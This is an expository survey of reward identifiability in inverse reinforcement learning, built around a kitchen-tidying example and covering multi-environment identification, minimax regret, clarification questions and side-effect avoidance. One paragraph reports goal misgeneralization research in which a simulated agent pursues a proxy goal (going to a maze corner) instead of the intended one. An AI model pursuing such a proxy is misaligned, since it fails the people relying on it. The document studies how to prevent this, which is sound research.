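These experiments would work just as well if the learner couldn't see the actions, because one action leaves the agent where it is and the other moves it, so the next state shows which one it took. The learner also knows the dynamics because it set them. The result is therefore encouraging for outcome data, but only for someone who can build an environment in which different choices lead to different states. Nobody can set up such choices in a real home, for example by offering a resident either a kitchen that is certain to be cluttered or a 30% chance of a filthy one.

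Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can only choose from a fixed list of environments. They prove that if the learner always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, it needs more experiments than the best possible plan by at most a logarithmic factor. In their simulated mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

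### Two environments, or two levels of patience

For logit choosers, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues start from the equation that gave the exact size of the ambiguity, r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]. If the same reward applies in two environments, the right-hand side must be the same in both, so

log π1(a|s) − log π2(a|s) = V2(s) − V1(s) + γ1E1[V1(s')] − γ2E2[V2(s')].

With observed choices, the learner knows the left-hand side. The unknowns are the two value functions, which contain 2n numbers if there are n states, and there is one equation for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that the solution determines the reward up to a constant when the environments are "value-distinguishing", which in effect means that no potential except a constant can go undetected in both.

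Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places I − γ1T1(a) beside I − γ2T2(a), where T1(a) and T2(a) are the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stacks these rows of blocks into one matrix. The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which is one short of the maximum because the harmless constant remains undetermined. In the clean-or-messy kitchen the required rank is 3, and the matrix reaches it whenever the two gaps differ.

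Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. Real environments may be less varied. Suppose the kitchen can be clean, cluttered or dirty, tidying is always equally unpleasant, and the evening's state doesn't affect the next morning. The learner must then find three numbers: the value of clean over dirty, the value of cluttered over dirty, and c. Each kitchen contributes one equation, so two aren't enough, but three are if tidying shifts the balance between clutter and dirt differently in at least one of them.

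Rolland and colleagues also prove that a learner can't identify preferences about exogenous variables, which the person can't influence, however many environments it observes. For example, it couldn't detect a love of sunny days even if some environments were sunnier than others.

Two people in the same environment can also be enough if they differ only in patience. Suppose that for both residents, a clean morning is worth 2 when it arrives and c is 1, but one discounts the next day by a factor of 0.9 and the other by 0.5. Their net values for tidying are 0.26 and −0.3, and the learner can use the difference to separate taste from effort. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from one person, so it fails when clutter and dirt are equally likely after either action. It is also hard to use, because the learner would have to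 know how patient each resident is and that their tastes are otherwise the same.

All of these theorems assume the policies are known. If the learner knows the dynamics and the actions have linearly independent effects in every state, it can first recover each policy from the outcomes and then apply the theorems unchanged. When it can't recover the policies, several environments may still help. For example, the learner can't tell from one clean rate how often the resident tidies, wipes or rests. But the logit model has only three unknowns, w and the unpleasantness of tidying and of wiping, and three kitchens with known dynamics give three equations. These equations are nonlinear and may have more than one solution.

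### Environments that differ only slightly

A yes-or-no test of rank can mislead a learner with limited data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the person gets a reward of 1 for being in the second. In one environment, neither action has any effect. In the other, one action in one state changes the odds of reaching the second state by a small amount β. Together, the two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the person's choices are nearly random, and the opposite reward predicts nearly random choices too. An agent trained on the opposite reward in a third environment, where it can choose to stay in the second state or leave, will tend to leave.

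Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with the angle between the two environments' sets of undetectable changes to the reward. The smaller the angle, the more precisely the learner must know the policies. Errors in the estimated dynamics cause a related problem, because two identical environments will look slightly different if the learner estimates each from a sample. Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass the test before the learner can trust the result.

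Hidden choices change which environments are useful. The table shows the standard error of w for the resident with w = 2 and c = 1, after 10,000 nights in the usual kitchen and 10,000 in a second one with known dynamics and q0 = 0.2:

| What tidying adds in the second kitchen | With a camera | From mornings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | no estimate |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

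With a camera, the most informative of the three kitchens is the one where tidying has no effect. Anyone who tidies there does so for its own sake, so the tidying rate reveals c. But that kitchen is useless if we observe only the mornings. The first environment in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example has the same drawback, so passing the rank test doesn't guarantee that outcomes will identify the reward, even with unlimited data.

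The latest work on choosing environments relies on recorded actions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner try each available environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then pick the one from which it would learn most about the parts of the reward it is least sure of. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They prove that the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner knows how noisy the choices are. A version for outcome data would have to score environments by what can be learned from the outcomes, which could reverse their ranking, as the table shows.

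### Will the reward carry over?

A learner that only has to predict what the resident would do in one new kitchen may not need to know the reward completely. The pairs (2, 1) and (4, 2.4) fit the usual kitchen equally well, and they make the same prediction for any new kitchen that also has a gap of 0.7. But if the gap falls to 0.3, the first pair implies tidying on 40% of nights and the second on 23%.

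Rolland and colleagues prove in general that every reward that fits the observed environments gives the right behaviour in a new one exactly when observing an expert there would teach the learner nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent. Because the wind is exogenous, the reward could never be fully identified, and a fifth expert revealed nothing more about it than the first four had. Even so, a reward learned from four experts, each under a different wind pattern, produced optimal behaviour under patterns they had not faced.

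Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require much more. Every reward that fits must give the same behaviour under all dynamics close to the original, and under any limits on what the person may do. They prove that this is possible only if the learner has recovered the reward up to a constant. The learner can't do that from one environment without restricting the possible rewards in advance. The result is less severe in practice than it sounds, because rewards that fail this requirement can still give nearly the same behaviour. For example, if the gap rises from 0.7 to 0.71, the log odds of tidying are 0.42 under the pair (2, 1) and 0.44 under (4, 2.4). Their later paper proves that a reward learned from one person carries over approximately when the dynamics change only a little.

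Limits on behaviour also widen the identified set. In one example, a person gets 2 more from the second of two actions than from the first and would take it 88% of the time, but a rule caps it at 75%. A learner that doesn't know about the cap will infer an advantage of 1.1, while one that does can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1. The learner is in the same position if a resident tidies on every night their shifts allow, which is at most three in four.

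Restricting the possible rewards can replace further environments. Rolland and colleagues use a standard model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for outside reasons. Two versions of the model, with different amounts of variation in productivity, don't identify an unrestricted reward. But if the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two versions identify all three weights exactly. Economists have good reason to think that companies care about those three things, but a list of everything that matters to someone about their kitchen would be harder to defend.

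### Tastes that change with the kitchen

Comparing environments works only if the reward stays the same, and whatever changes the dynamics may also change the reward. Suppose tidying works less well in the new flat because the sink is old and slow, which also makes tidying more unpleasant. The resident has w = 2 in every flat, but c is 1 where the gap is 0.7 and 1.5 where it is 0.3. The log odds are 0.4 and −0.9, and the learner will conclude that w is 3.25 and c is 1.875.

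Data from a third kitchen may not reveal the mistake. If the gap there is 0.5 and c is 1.25, the log odds are −0.25, exactly what the learner would predict from its wrong answer. As long as the effort rises in step with the loss of effectiveness, data from any number of kitchens will fit w = 3.25. The learner needs evidence about the effort itself, such as how long tidying takes in each flat.

Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as their environment changes, such as when they get a dishwasher. This at least avoids assuming that different people share the same tastes. But the person also has to know what the new machine can do, and adding environments can't determine how rational they are, because the reversed planner fits their behavior in every environment.

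If tastes change, the learner could assume that they change rarely. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for the reward with the fewest changes that still explains the observed choices. Its algorithm works backwards from the last period, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward explains the choices, then starting a new one. The paper proves that this finds the fewest possible changes.

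The method needs recorded actions, known dynamics and a great deal of data. In a simulated five-by-five grid where the reward changed five times in 50 steps, it found all five changes from 8 million recorded trajectories, 3.5 on average from a million, and 1.1 from 200,000. With little data, it treats real changes as noise. So even if a learner finds no change between two kitchens, the resident's tastes may still have changed.

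Even perfect detection of a change wouldn't show what had changed. If the resident's tidying rate drops from 60% to 50%, either a fall of 0.57 in w or a rise of 0.4 in c would explain it on its own. If the learner observes only the mornings, it sees the clean rate fall from 62% to 55%, and a dishwasher that no longer works as well could also explain that.

### A month of footage

A small amount of data with recorded actions helps in a different way, by letting the learner estimate both the tidying rate and the dynamics. Suppose the learner has observed years of mornings, with a clean rate of 62%, and then gets 30 nights of camera footage in which the resident tidies 18 times. From the footage alone, it can estimate the tidying rate at 60%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. It can also roughly estimate q1 and q0, and combine these with the clean rate to get a second estimate of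 the tidying rate. Using both estimates reduces the standard error to about 6 points, as if the learner had twice as much footage. If the dynamics then stay the same, it can keep using q1 and q0 to interpret mornings after the camera is gone.

People may behave differently on camera. If the resident tidies more often because someone is watching, the tidying rate in the footage will be higher than usual, but the estimates of q1 and q0 will still be right as long as tidying and resting have their usual effects. If the resident also scrubs harder than usual, the learner will overestimate q1 and then underestimate how often they tidy in private.

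Footage from one kitchen still can't separate taste from effort, however long it runs.

### Answers that don't match behaviour

The learner might be able to tell the two residents apart without a second kitchen by asking each what a machine that tidied equally well would be worth per night. If they answered truthfully, the indifferent resident would say 0 and the one with w = 10 would say 7. But people don't always do what they say they would, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias. If the second resident doubled their answer to 14, the learner would infer w = 20 and c = 14, but it would still know which resident wanted a clean kitchen.

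Méango, Henry and Mourifié (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, build a method on the idea that people's answers about hypothetical choices can be wrong and still show how people differ. The evidence they review is mixed. Some studies found that hypothetical choices gave much the same estimates as real ones, and others found systematic errors. They therefore use the answers to sort people into types, rather than as predictions, and then look at what each type does.

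For example, suppose half of all households are keen on tidiness and half are relaxed. Keen households tidy on 80% of nights if they have a dishwasher and 60% if they don't. Relaxed households tidy on 40% of nights with a dishwasher and 20% without. A dishwasher therefore raises tidying by 20 points in both groups. But three quarters of keen households have a dishwasher, compared with a quarter of relaxed ones. Households with a dishwasher tidy on 70% of nights overall and households without one on 30%, so comparing these two rates would give an effect of 40 points.

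Now a survey asks everyone how often they would tidy if they had a dishwasher. Keen households say 95% and relaxed ones say 70%. Both exaggerate, but the learner can tell each household's type from its answer. If it can also match the survey to the records of behaviour, it can compare households of the same type and find the true effect of 20 points.

The survey and the records often cover different people. The learner then knows that three quarters of dishwasher owners are keen, but not how often each type tidies. If everyone had a dishwasher, the average tidying rate could be anywhere from 47% to 80%, and if nobody had one, from 20% to 53%. The effect of having a dishwasher therefore lies between −7 and 60 percentage points, so its sign is uncertain. Méango and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for the general case. In their simulation of retirement decisions, the true retirement rate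 was 50% in either state of health. The bounds were 37% to 65% for good health and 35% to 56% for bad health.

The method fails if different types give the same answers. For example, relaxed households might also say 95% because they are embarrassed to admit how rarely they tidy, and the survey could not then tell the types apart. It also fails if someone's type changes between the survey and the behaviour. The method predicts how choices respond to a dishwasher, but it does not give values for w and c.

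If choices weren't recorded, the learner could apply the same formula to clean mornings instead of nights of tidying. It would then estimate how much cleaner kitchens would be if everyone had a dishwasher, but not how much of the improvement would come from people tidying more and how much from the machine.

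## Does the remaining uncertainty matter for what a learner should do?

A learner can often act well without knowing exactly what someone wants. The indifferent resident (w = 0, c = 0) and the one who loves a clean kitchen but hates tidying (w = 10, c = 7) each tidy on half of all nights, so a learner can predict whether the kitchen will be clean tomorrow without knowing which of them lives there. It does need to know if it has to decide whether to tidy for them.

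### Compare the best actions, not the rewards

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether the ambiguity matters. It is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer to the learner's question, such as what to predict or which action is best, even if the rewards themselves are very different.

Suppose a robot helper can tidy in the resident's place. It raises the chance of a clean morning by 0.7, as the resident's own tidying would, and has a running cost of 2 in the same units as w. Since 0.7w = c for both residents, tidying and resting are worth the same to them, apart from the taste shocks. The helper gives them the benefit of tidying without the effort, which is worth 0.7w more than either option. After subtracting the running cost, the net gain is 0.7w − 2.

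| What the learner has to decide | Gain if w = 0 | Gain if w = 10 | Is the ambiguity harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to remind the resident to tidy | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Whether to run the helper at a cost of 2 | −2 | 5 | no |
| Whether to run the helper at a cost of 8 | −8 | −1 | yes |

A resident who gets a reminder still has to make the effort, so the reminder's value depends on 0.7w − c, which the learner can work out from the mornings if it knows the dynamics. The helper's value depends only on w, which the learner can't work out from the mornings. Ambiguity that doesn't affect predictions about a person can therefore still affect how to help them. But at a running cost of 8, neither resident should have the helper, so the learner can decide this without knowing w.

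The test shows only whether an ambiguity is harmful, but the learner also needs to know how much it could lose. A resident with w = 2.8 would lose 0.04 a night from the cheaper helper, and one with w = 2.9 would gain 0.03. The ambiguity between them therefore counts as harmful, although a wrong decision would hardly matter.

### Five nights in seven

An action's regret is how much less of the person's true reward it earns than the best action would. If the learner knows only that w is between 0 and 10, always helping risks a regret of 2 a night and never helping risks 5. Helping on a share p of nights has an expected regret of 2p if w = 0 and 5(1 − p) if w = 10. Setting p = 5/7 makes these equal and caps the expected regret at 10/7, or about 1.43 a night. Values of w between 0 and 10 give less regret because the gain or loss from helping is then smaller.

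Choosing the action with the smallest possible maximum regret is called minimax regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments, A and B. If the average outcome lies between LA and UA under A and between LB and UB under B, and either treatment might be better, the share that should get B is

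(UB − LA) / [(UB − LA) + (UA − LB)].

If A is no help, fixed at 0, and B is help, between −2 and 5, the share is again 5/7. Manski argues for dividing people between the treatments because this makes each kind of mistake smaller, though it allows both. Giving everyone the same treatment rules out one kind but leaves the other at full size.

If the learner must either always help or never help, always helping is the minimax-regret choice, with a maximum regret of 2. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for treatments in general. When the bounds on an effect exclude zero, everyone in the same observed circumstances should get the better option. When they include zero, the planner should randomise or, if it can't, treat when the two bounds add up to more than zero (here they add up to 3).

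A planner may not be free to treat identical people differently. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment can forbid it, which raises the maximum regret. If a landlord lent helpers to five of seven identical tenants, the other two might complain. That problem doesn't arise when a single resident gets help on five nights a week.

With limited data, the case for dividing also depends on how the planner measures regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a planner who averages the square of regret over possible samples should always divide, however narrow the identified set. In the kitchen example with unlimited mornings, squaring regret doesn't change the best division, because 2p and 5(1 − p) are still equal at p = 5/7.

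### Learning a reward with the decision in mind

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this reasoning to reward learning in general. They object that the test from Skalse and colleagues is hard to check except in simple cases and doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. In their set-up, each piece of feedback restricts the true reward to some set, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of these restrictions. An application consists of the options x that the learner can choose from, and a loss L(r, x) for choosing x when the true reward is r. The learner picks the x that minimises

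max L(r, x), taken over every r in the feasible set.

Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. In the kitchen, x is the share of nights on which to help, the loss is the regret, and the uninformativeness is 10/7. If the application is to imitate the resident instead, the uninformativeness of the same data is zero. Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. An algorithm that picked w = 0 would never help, and would give no warning that this might lose 5 a night.

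The Rob-ReL algorithm solves a narrower problem, estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value that the feasible set allows, reports the midpoint, and gives half the distance between them as the maximum error. For the helper, it would report a gain of 1.5, with a maximum error of 3.5.

Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations that are within a known distance of optimal, and comparisons between trajectories or between policies. These restrict the reward to a convex set (any mixture of two feasible rewards is also feasible), which makes the largest and smallest differences practical to compute. The algorithm estimates the policies from recorded behaviour and the dynamics from a simulator. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen margin ε. The number of samples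 and computing steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the length of the problem and 1/ε. They assume that at least one reward satisfies every restriction with room to spare.

In the paper's one experiment, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. Without knowing these values, the learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left on a three-lane road where these objects lie. The true difference is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL narrowed the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02 and reported the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But Rob-ReL's range includes zero, so the learner still couldn't tell which policy Alice preferred.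 The researchers also gave the learner the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

The general set-up could use outcome data as feedback, because a clean rate also restricts the possible rewards. But when the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to consider combinations of reward and dynamics. These don't generally form a convex set, so Rob-ReL's calculations wouldn't carry over directly.

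Minimax regret can also guide training when the true goal is known but rarely conflicts with another goal the learner might pick up. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse trained to get a high average reward may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, because this rarely lowers its reward. They prove that training to minimise regret in the worst maze avoids this, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In their experiments, current methods for such training were more robust than the standard method but still sometimes failed. The approach also needs a reliable score in the mazes where the two goals conflict, which a learner with only outcome data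 doesn't have.

### Worst case or average?

Maximin, a more pessimistic rule than minimax regret, picks the action whose worst result is least bad. If we count a night without the helper as 0 for everyone, a learner using maximin never helps, because helping could lead to −2. But this answer depends on the constant in each resident's reward, which no choice can reveal. Suppose the resident with w = 10 values a messy kitchen at 0 and a clean one at 10. A night is worth 2 to them without the helper and 7 with it, so the worst case is still the indifferent resident, and the learner never helps. Subtracting 10 from that resident's reward in both states doesn't affect their behaviour, but a night is now worth −8 to them without the helper and −3 with it, so the learner always helps. Regret compares actions under the same reward, so the constant cancels.

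Minimax regret has problems too. It assumes that one unit of reward means the same for both residents, and its answer depends on the most extreme rewards the learner considers possible. If w could be as high as 100, the learner should help on 34 nights out of 35. If w could be anything from −10 to 10, it should help on only 5 out of 14. A second paper by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, points out that with no limit on the rewards, the maximum regret can be infinite whatever the learner does, and that it's unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

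Suppose a Bayesian learner assigns probability P to w = 10 and the rest to w = 0. Its expected gain from helping is 7P − 2, so it should help when P is above 2/7. Since observing the mornings never changes P, a learner that starts at 20% will never help, and one that starts at 40% always will.

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely can favour some policies over others. For example, if w and c both lie between −1 and 1, then 0.7w − c is at most 1.7, so the learner has assumed in advance that the resident tidies on at most 85% of nights.

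They propose a prior that favours no policy in the observed environment, and show that the learner can then plan with the average of the feasible rewards. Under logit choice, this average is the logarithm of the policy, up to a change of scale and an added constant. In their simulations, the agent mostly repeated the expert's actions, even in a grid where the arrow actions moved it the opposite way. The method works poorly for the helper in this kitchen. The logarithm of the policy assigns no value to cleanliness, so the learner would never help.

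Another approach lies between the average and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies language models trained on human feedback, where the learned reward is also uncertain. Its cautious rule replaces an uncertain reward r with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is large, this is close to the average, and when β is small, it is close to the worst case. If the two residents are equally likely, the helper's gain counts as 0.36 when β is 5 and −1.31 when β is 1, so the decision depends on β. In the language-model setting, β comes from the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the kitchen, somebody would have to choose both β and the prior.

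Which rule is better depends mainly on where the prior comes from. If a good survey found that only one in a thousand such residents had w = 10, a learner using minimax regret would still help on five nights in seven, and nearly everyone would lose 10/7 a night for no benefit. A Bayesian learner would sensibly leave them alone. If there is no such evidence, a learner can at least use minimax regret to limit the loss without inventing a probability. Manski adds that when no action is at least as good as the others in every possible case, a planner can call its choice reasonable but not optimal.

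### When is it worth asking?

The helper only needs to know whether 0.7w is more than 2, so it could ask the resident whether a nightly tidy is worth the running cost. A truthful answer removes all the regret. If the question causes the resident 10 units of bother, asking makes up for that in a week by avoiding a regret of 10/7 a night. Even if the resident reported twice their true w, the helper would make a mistake only when w is between 1.43 and 2.86, and would never lose more than 1 a night.

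*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) shows that a learner can find an optimal policy while still uncertain about much of the reward function. Its method computes the minimax-regret policy, then asks whether a particular reward is above some number. It picks a reward that matters either to that policy or to the alternative that gives that policy the most regret. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 rewards. The simulated users always answered correctly, which real people may not do.

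*Value of Information* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI assistants, which ask a question only if the expected improvement in their decision outweighs the burden of asking. If the two residents are equally likely, always helping has an expected gain of 1.5 a night and knowing the answer raises it to 2.5, so the answer is worth 1 a night. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask for clarification.

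Instead of asking, an assistant may be able to act and let the person object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the benefit of asking a question with that of acting and being corrected, and reports more successful tasks with fewer questions than other methods. Acting first makes sense for tidying, since one unwanted night of help does little harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so a question about the kitchen can use up patience that the assistant needs for something more important.

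The resident could also be given a switch for the helper. If they know what the helper does and bear its running cost, then under logit choice the resident with w = 10 turns it on 99% of the time and the indifferent one 12% of the time. Expected regret is at most 0.28 a night for any w, about a fifth of the lowest limit the learner could guarantee by itself.

### When is it better to leave things alone?

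Never helping has the largest possible regret in this example, even though it may look cautious. Doing nothing is a better choice when a mistake would be serious and permanent and waiting does little harm. Suppose the helper finds a jar of cloudy liquid by the sink at night. Pouring it away gains 1 if it is dirty water and loses 50 if it is the resident's sourdough starter. Leaving it has a regret of at most 1. Under the minimax-regret rule, the helper would pour it away with probability 1/51, which lowers the maximum regret only to 0.98. The helper also can't spread this decision over many nights, because it can empty the jar only once. If waking the resident to ask has a penalty of 5, the helper should leave the jar and ask in the morning.

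Leaving things alone also needs a definition. A helper that tried to keep the kitchen unchanged might stop the resident from making breakfast. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that methods for avoiding side effects typically penalise differences from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But if the helper empties the bin at midnight and each hour is compared with a world in which it had never acted, the empty bin may count as a new change every hour until morning. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which counts the change once. It also penalises only changes that look harmful, so the helper needs some estimate of what matters.

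Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, argue that an agent should change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to, and should use minimax regret to choose which others to ask about. If the helper had permission to wash dishes but not to empty jars, it could tidy around the sourdough and would need to ask about the jar only if it were in the way.
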